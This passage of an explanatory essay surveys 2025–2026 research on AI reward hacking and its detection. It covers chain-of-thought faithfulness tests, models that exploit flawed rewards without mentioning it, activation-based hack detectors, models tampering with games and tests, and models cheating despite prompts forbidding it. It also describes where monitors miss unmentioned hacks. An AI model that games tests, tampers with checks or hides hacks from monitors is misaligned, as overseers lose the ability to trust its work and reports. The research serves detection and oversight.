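Other tests from 2025 seemed to give the opposite result. Anthropic gave its Claude models difficult questions and a clue to each answer, such as a supposed grading function that accepted only answer A. A model that answered correctly had presumably used the clue, but its chain of thought did not always mention it.

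METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the experiment in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) and got the same result for Claude Sonnet 3.7. It then replaced the multiple-choice questions with mathematics problems whose answers were whole numbers, so that models couldn't guess, and kept only problems that a model had failed ten times out of ten. It also wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty and measured how well each model could work out a clue without writing anything down. By this measure, the clues copied from Anthropic were trivial, so a model had no need to reason about them in writing.

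METR also distinguished a strict standard of faithfulness, which requires the chain of thought to acknowledge the clue, from a relaxed one, which requires only that it include the main steps. If the clue is "7 + 8 × 2", a model that multiplies 8 by 2, adds 7, and attributes the sum to a dream meets only the relaxed standard. A model that shows no steps and attributes the answer 23 to divine inspiration meets neither.

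METR found only three runs that plausibly failed the relaxed standard among 21,272 where the clue was too complex to use without written reasoning. It then gave OpenAI's o3 the problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and asked whether the model had solved the problem. As a detector, o3 caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2% of the others. It still caught 99% when the clue was trivial, presumably because a correct answer without supporting work looks suspicious whether or not the model mentions a clue.

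Even though the detector clears 96.2% of honest runs, most of its alarms would be false if cheating were rare. If 100 runs out of 10,000 used a clue, it would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 376 honest runs, so only about one alarm in five would be correct. METR also had to use a somewhat unnatural prompt to make the models rely on the clues, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 normally ignored many of them more than 85% of the time. That prompt may have made the models mention the clues more often. METR tried to correct for this with prompts meant to make the reasoning less revealing, and reports that the results held up under modest pressure of this kind.

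Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, found a similar contrast in seven more recent models. They presented the same biasing detail either in a casual remark or with an explicit instruction to act on it and hide its influence. When the instruction changed a model's behaviour, a monitor detected the influence in 60% to 94% of cases. For casual remarks, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of the four kinds of task. In one of these two, everyday choices such as booking a flight, detection rose from 12% to 51% when the remark could affect the choice only if the model reasoned through several facts.

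About half of the cases still go undetected, far more than METR found. One likely reason is that METR's models could not get the answer without the clue, whereas a remark about an airline only influences a choice that the model can also justify by price or departure time.

### Hacks that a model learns without describing them

The clues and remarks were in the prompt, whereas OpenAI's agent learned its hacks from a flawed reward. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, tested whether models describe hacks learned in this way. They trained two copies of a model on the same prompts, one with a correct reward and one with a flawed reward. They did this for three open models and three tasks:

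- In the length task, the prompt set a word limit, but the flawed reward went to answers that exceeded it.
- In the judging task, the model compared two responses that people liked equally, but the flawed reward favoured the one written by Google's Gemini.
- In the coding task, the flawed reward went to programs that passed some of their ten tests but not all of them.

The models learned to exploit the flawed rewards, hacking at least 93% of the time on the first two tasks. On the coding task, they produced partly failing programs 59% to 67% of the time, compared with 11% to 15% for copies trained on the correct reward. A monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged only 18% of the hacks on average. In the length task, some answers were three times too long even though the reasoning was mostly about keeping to the limit.

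The researchers also used a score that allows for failures the flawed reward did not cause, since an honest program can have a bug too:

score = (F / R) × √(N₁N₀)

F is the share of hacks that the monitor flags, and R is the share of hacks due to the flawed reward. F / R is capped at 1. N₁ is the share that the monitor leaves unflagged among non-hacking outputs from the copy trained with the flawed reward, and N₀ is the share it leaves unflagged among all outputs from the copy trained with the correct reward. On the coding task, one model hacked 67% of the time after training with the flawed reward and 15% after training with the correct one, so R is (0.67 − 0.15) / 0.67, or about 0.78. A monitor that flagged 18% of the hacks and raised no false alarms would score 0.18 / 0.78, or about 0.23 out of 1. The average score in the study was 0.13.

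The 18% and OpenAI's 95% measure different things because OpenAI's better monitor saw the agent's actions as well as its reasoning, whereas Yan and Hewitt's monitor saw only the task and the reasoning. In the length task, counting the words would have caught every hack.

The hacks also differed in kind. An agent that edits "verify" to pass the tests has to find out what they check and then change the right file, and writing down a plan helps. Exceeding a word limit needs no plan, so training can change this habit directly, without changing the reasoning. The prompt also didn't mention the flawed reward. The coding task fits this account less well, because one might expect a model to plan a program that fails only some tests. However, the results for that task varied a lot between training runs, and rewarding faulty programs is an odd stand-in for the usual flaw, which is rewarding programs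 that only appear to work.

A chain of thought that describes a hack is therefore good evidence of one, especially if the agent's actions match. The absence of any mention of a hack is much weaker evidence that there wasn't one.

Yan and Hewitt made the reasoning more useful by adding a description of what the reward favoured to the prompts during training. To get this description, they showed a language model a sample of training outputs and their rewards, had it propose descriptions, and kept the one that most helped an untrained model earn reward. The models then mentioned the flawed reward in their reasoning, for instance by writing that they needed to produce a "buggy solution". Monitoring scores rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

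The description may be as valuable as the improved reasoning. A developer who reads that the reward favours programs with bugs can correct the specification without monitoring the model.

### Detecting a hack from internal activity

Researchers have also tried to detect hacks without relying on what the model writes. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 173,561 attempts at competitive programming problems by Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The model had up to three turns to write a program, run the tests and revise its work. It could edit the tests in one version of the task but only read them in the other.

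GPT-5.4 labelled the attempts based on the final files and test results. An attempt counted as a shortcut if, for example, the coding model had tampered with the tests or written the expected outputs directly into the program, whether or not this worked. A person checked 305 of the labels with help from a language model and agreed with 97% of them.

The main detector reads the model's activity at each token, the small units in which it writes, and computes

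uᵢ = w · hᵢ + b

Here hᵢ is the rescaled activity from two layers at token i, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The detector's overall score is the average of the eight highest values of u, because a shortcut may take up only a few tokens and a plain average would dilute it. If eight of 600 tokens have a value of 5 and the rest have 0, the plain average is 0.07, but the average of the top eight is 5.

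Jiang and colleagues measured detection performance by AUC, comparing shortcuts only with honest attempts at the same problem. Otherwise, a detector could score well just by recognising the problems on which the model tends to cheat.

| Detector | All problems | Editable tests | Read-only tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B asked to judge the attempt | 0.785 | 0.672 | 0.995 |
| 22 simple features of the final files | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.973 |
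| Internal activity | 0.987 | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| Internal activity and file features combined | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.999 |

The detector based on internal activity was hardly better overall than simple features of the files, such as whether the program contains the expected outputs, and it was slightly worse when the model could edit the tests. The comparison may favour the file features, because GPT-5.4 had access to some of the same information when it assigned the labels. Internal activity is also available before the files are finished, and the detector already had an AUC of 0.949 three quarters of the way through the model's last turn.

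The choice of labels mattered more than the choice between these two detectors. Training only on successful exploits, meaning shortcuts that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, lowered the main detector's AUC for shortcut attempts from 0.981 to 0.650 on problems with editable tests. Under this scheme, an attempt is labelled innocent if the model deletes one test but another still fails. Some other detectors fell well below 0.5, so they tended to rank shortcuts as less suspicious than honest work. There were few successful exploits to learn from, and 80% came from three problems, but the difference remained when the training examples were matched more closely.

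These high scores come from a model that was either instructed to pass by any means or told that reproducing the expected outputs counted as success. With a neutral prompt and read-only tests, it took shortcuts in only 0.9% of 4,000 attempts. The detectors still had AUCs between 0.96 and 1.00 on attempts made without permission to cheat.

The detectors were less reliable on unfamiliar kinds of cheating. Those trained without examples of test tampering detected it with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.82. In a different programming environment, one version of the detector reached 0.917, but the version that had done best in the original environment reached only 0.634. A developer would have to test the detector again in each new setting.

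### What the labels teach a detector

A detector learns whatever separates the examples its developers give it, and that may be something other than cheating. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) fine-tuned three small models from the Qwen, Llama and Falcon families. They trained one version of each on examples of reward hacking, mostly in everyday tasks, and a control version on ordinary instructions. They used sparse autoencoders to extract features from the models' activations, then trained a simple classifier on those features to tell the two versions apart. They averaged the classifier's output over the tokens of a response to estimate the probability of hacking.

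The label recorded which version had written a response, not whether it contained a hack. As with the COVID-19 X-rays, the classifier could also have used any consistent difference between the two sets of training examples, such as tone or length.

Wilhelm and colleagues therefore compared the detector's verdicts with GPT-4o's judgments of the answers. They included new versions of the models, trained on mixtures containing 5% to 90% hacking examples. F1 was between 0.76 and 0.96 for models trained on any hacking examples, and 1.00 for the controls. This agreement is reasonable, and is better evidence that the detector recognises hacking than the classifier's ability to separate the two original versions. The estimated probability also tended to rise with the share of hacking examples, but that would happen even if the detector had learned only the style of those examples.

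In Llama, the signal was strongest early in the chain of thought and then faded, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. A monitor that checked only the first part of the reasoning might therefore work for Llama but miss the problem in Qwen.

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, show how an explanation tool can learn a spurious correlation. To find features of good reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B, they trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activity as it processed 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions to reasoning problems. Some of the autoencoder's 16,384 features separated the two groups very well.

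To measure the separation, they used the silhouette score. For one solution it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance from the other solutions in its own group and b is its average distance from those in the other group. If a is 1 and b is 5, the score is 0.8, and if the two distances are equal, it is 0. Across all the features, the average score was 0.005, which means practically no separation. After the researchers kept only the features that distinguished the groups and projected them onto a simpler map, it was 0.79. They had chosen the features and measured the separation on the same solutions, so a high score was to be expected.

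They then checked what the selected features might be responding to. A classifier that only counted words and phrases could tell the two groups apart with an AUC of about 0.83, or 0.75 on held-out solutions. Three surface cues were enough for an AUC of 0.70: the solution's length, whether the reasoning section had a proper ending, and whether the final answer was in a box. The 0.70 figure varied considerably between tests.

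The box appeared in 99% of the high-reward solutions and 69% of the low-reward ones, so its presence alone partly distinguishes the two groups. A rule that labels solutions with a box "good reasoning" and all others "bad reasoning" would be right for 99% of the first group and 31% of the second, or 65% overall, without using any of the reasoning.

The researchers conclude that the features mostly reflect whether a solution is complete. This correlation is not purely accidental, because finishing an answer helps to earn a reward, but a feature for finished answers does not help distinguish sound reasoning from unsound. A sparse autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not separate the groups (it scored 0.012), which suggests that the separation depended on fitting these particular solutions.

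A hack detector could make the same mistake if, for example, programs that only pass the tests are usually shorter than programs that solve the task. The file features in the study by Jiang and colleagues are a useful check. If a few surface features predict hacks as well as a model's internal activity does, the detector's score is not good evidence that it has found anything beyond such features.

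### Changing what honest play costs

Outside researchers can't read the internal activity of closed models, and usually see only a summary of their reasoning. Kroiz and colleagues (2026) instead studied why GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro cheat at games by changing the situation. They gave each model a command line and had it play a program at chess and at a version of tic-tac-toe on a 6 × 6 board, where four in a row wins. The models couldn't beat the program honestly, but they could tamper with the game.

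When cheating was the only way to win at tic-tac-toe, the models cheated either almost never or almost always. That reveals little about their reasons, since a model may cheat because it sees no alternative. The researchers therefore let the models exchange points for hints. A win earned 10 points, and a loss or draw subtracted 1. Each hint gave an optimal move and subtracted p points, so winning with one hint earned 10 − p.

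As the price of hints rose, all three models bought fewer and cheated more, in both chess and tic-tac-toe. They almost never bought a hint at a price of 11, when winning with one would score −1 point, the same as losing. Kroiz and colleagues describe this as a cost-benefit analysis. Gemini 3 Pro cheated most readily and GPT-5 least. Three weaker models, o3-mini and two open models from OpenAI, often bought hints even at a price of 11, so their choices are weaker evidence of what they were trying to achieve.

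Points can't fully explain the models' choices, because winning by cheating earned the full 10 points, so a model that cared only about its score would never have bought a hint. One simple interpretation is that the models acted as if cheating carried a penalty, c, and bought the hint whenever p was lower than c. If c varied from run to run, the share of runs with a hint would fall gradually as p rose, as it did. The experiment can't show what c represents. It could be a reluctance to cheat, a belief that the user would object, or doubt that the hack would work.

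The researchers then varied how difficult the game seemed, using only tic-tac-toe. Before the official game, each model played a practice game against either a strong opponent or a very weak one. o3 and GPT-5 both cheated more and asked for hints more often after losing the practice game than after winning it. When the researchers only told the models that they had won or lost, the effect mostly disappeared for o3 and weakened for GPT-5. A test that only described the difficulty in the prompt could therefore have wrongly suggested that difficulty hardly mattered to o3. The result agrees with Gui's finding that coding models mostly look for leaked answers on the hardest problems.

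A further method was to rerun a game from different points. For action i, the researchers calculated

effect of action i = E[m | actions up to i] − E[m | actions up to i − 1]

Here m records whether the model ended up buying a hint or cheating, and E is the average over 20 reruns. For example, if the model buys a hint in 50% of the reruns that start just before an action and 20% of the reruns that start just after it, the action lowers the chance that the model buys a hint by 30 percentage points.

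The researchers found that o3 was more likely to cheat after it had tried to read the opponent's code. The attempt always failed because the code was compiled, so o3 can't have learned anything useful from it. Perhaps the reasoning that led to the attempt also led to the cheating, but the method treats an action and the reasoning behind it as one unit, so it can't separate their effects. With 20 reruns, a share near 50% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and the researchers examined only four of o3's games this way. They call the evidence moderate. The same method found no clear turning point for GPT-5.

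### Telling a model not to cheat

Telling a model not to cheat is a simpler change, and it tests whether the model cheats because it thinks cheating is allowed. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, describes coding problems that were impossible to solve honestly. The model cheated on 37.5% of them, and on 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. The figures for Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, were 45.0% and 37.5%. Misunderstanding what was allowed may explain some of the cheating, but both models still cheated when the prompt ruled it out.

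In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks with three versions of the prompt, and audited each of the 1,518 runs. With the normal prompt, models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. A simple request to solve the task legitimately did not stop the cheating. With a stricter prompt that listed prohibited behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more.

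The kind of cheating also changed. Under the normal prompt, models often searched the web for published solutions, while under the stricter prompts they more often probed the system that ran the test. An auditor who counted only web searches would have overestimated how much the stricter instructions reduced cheating.
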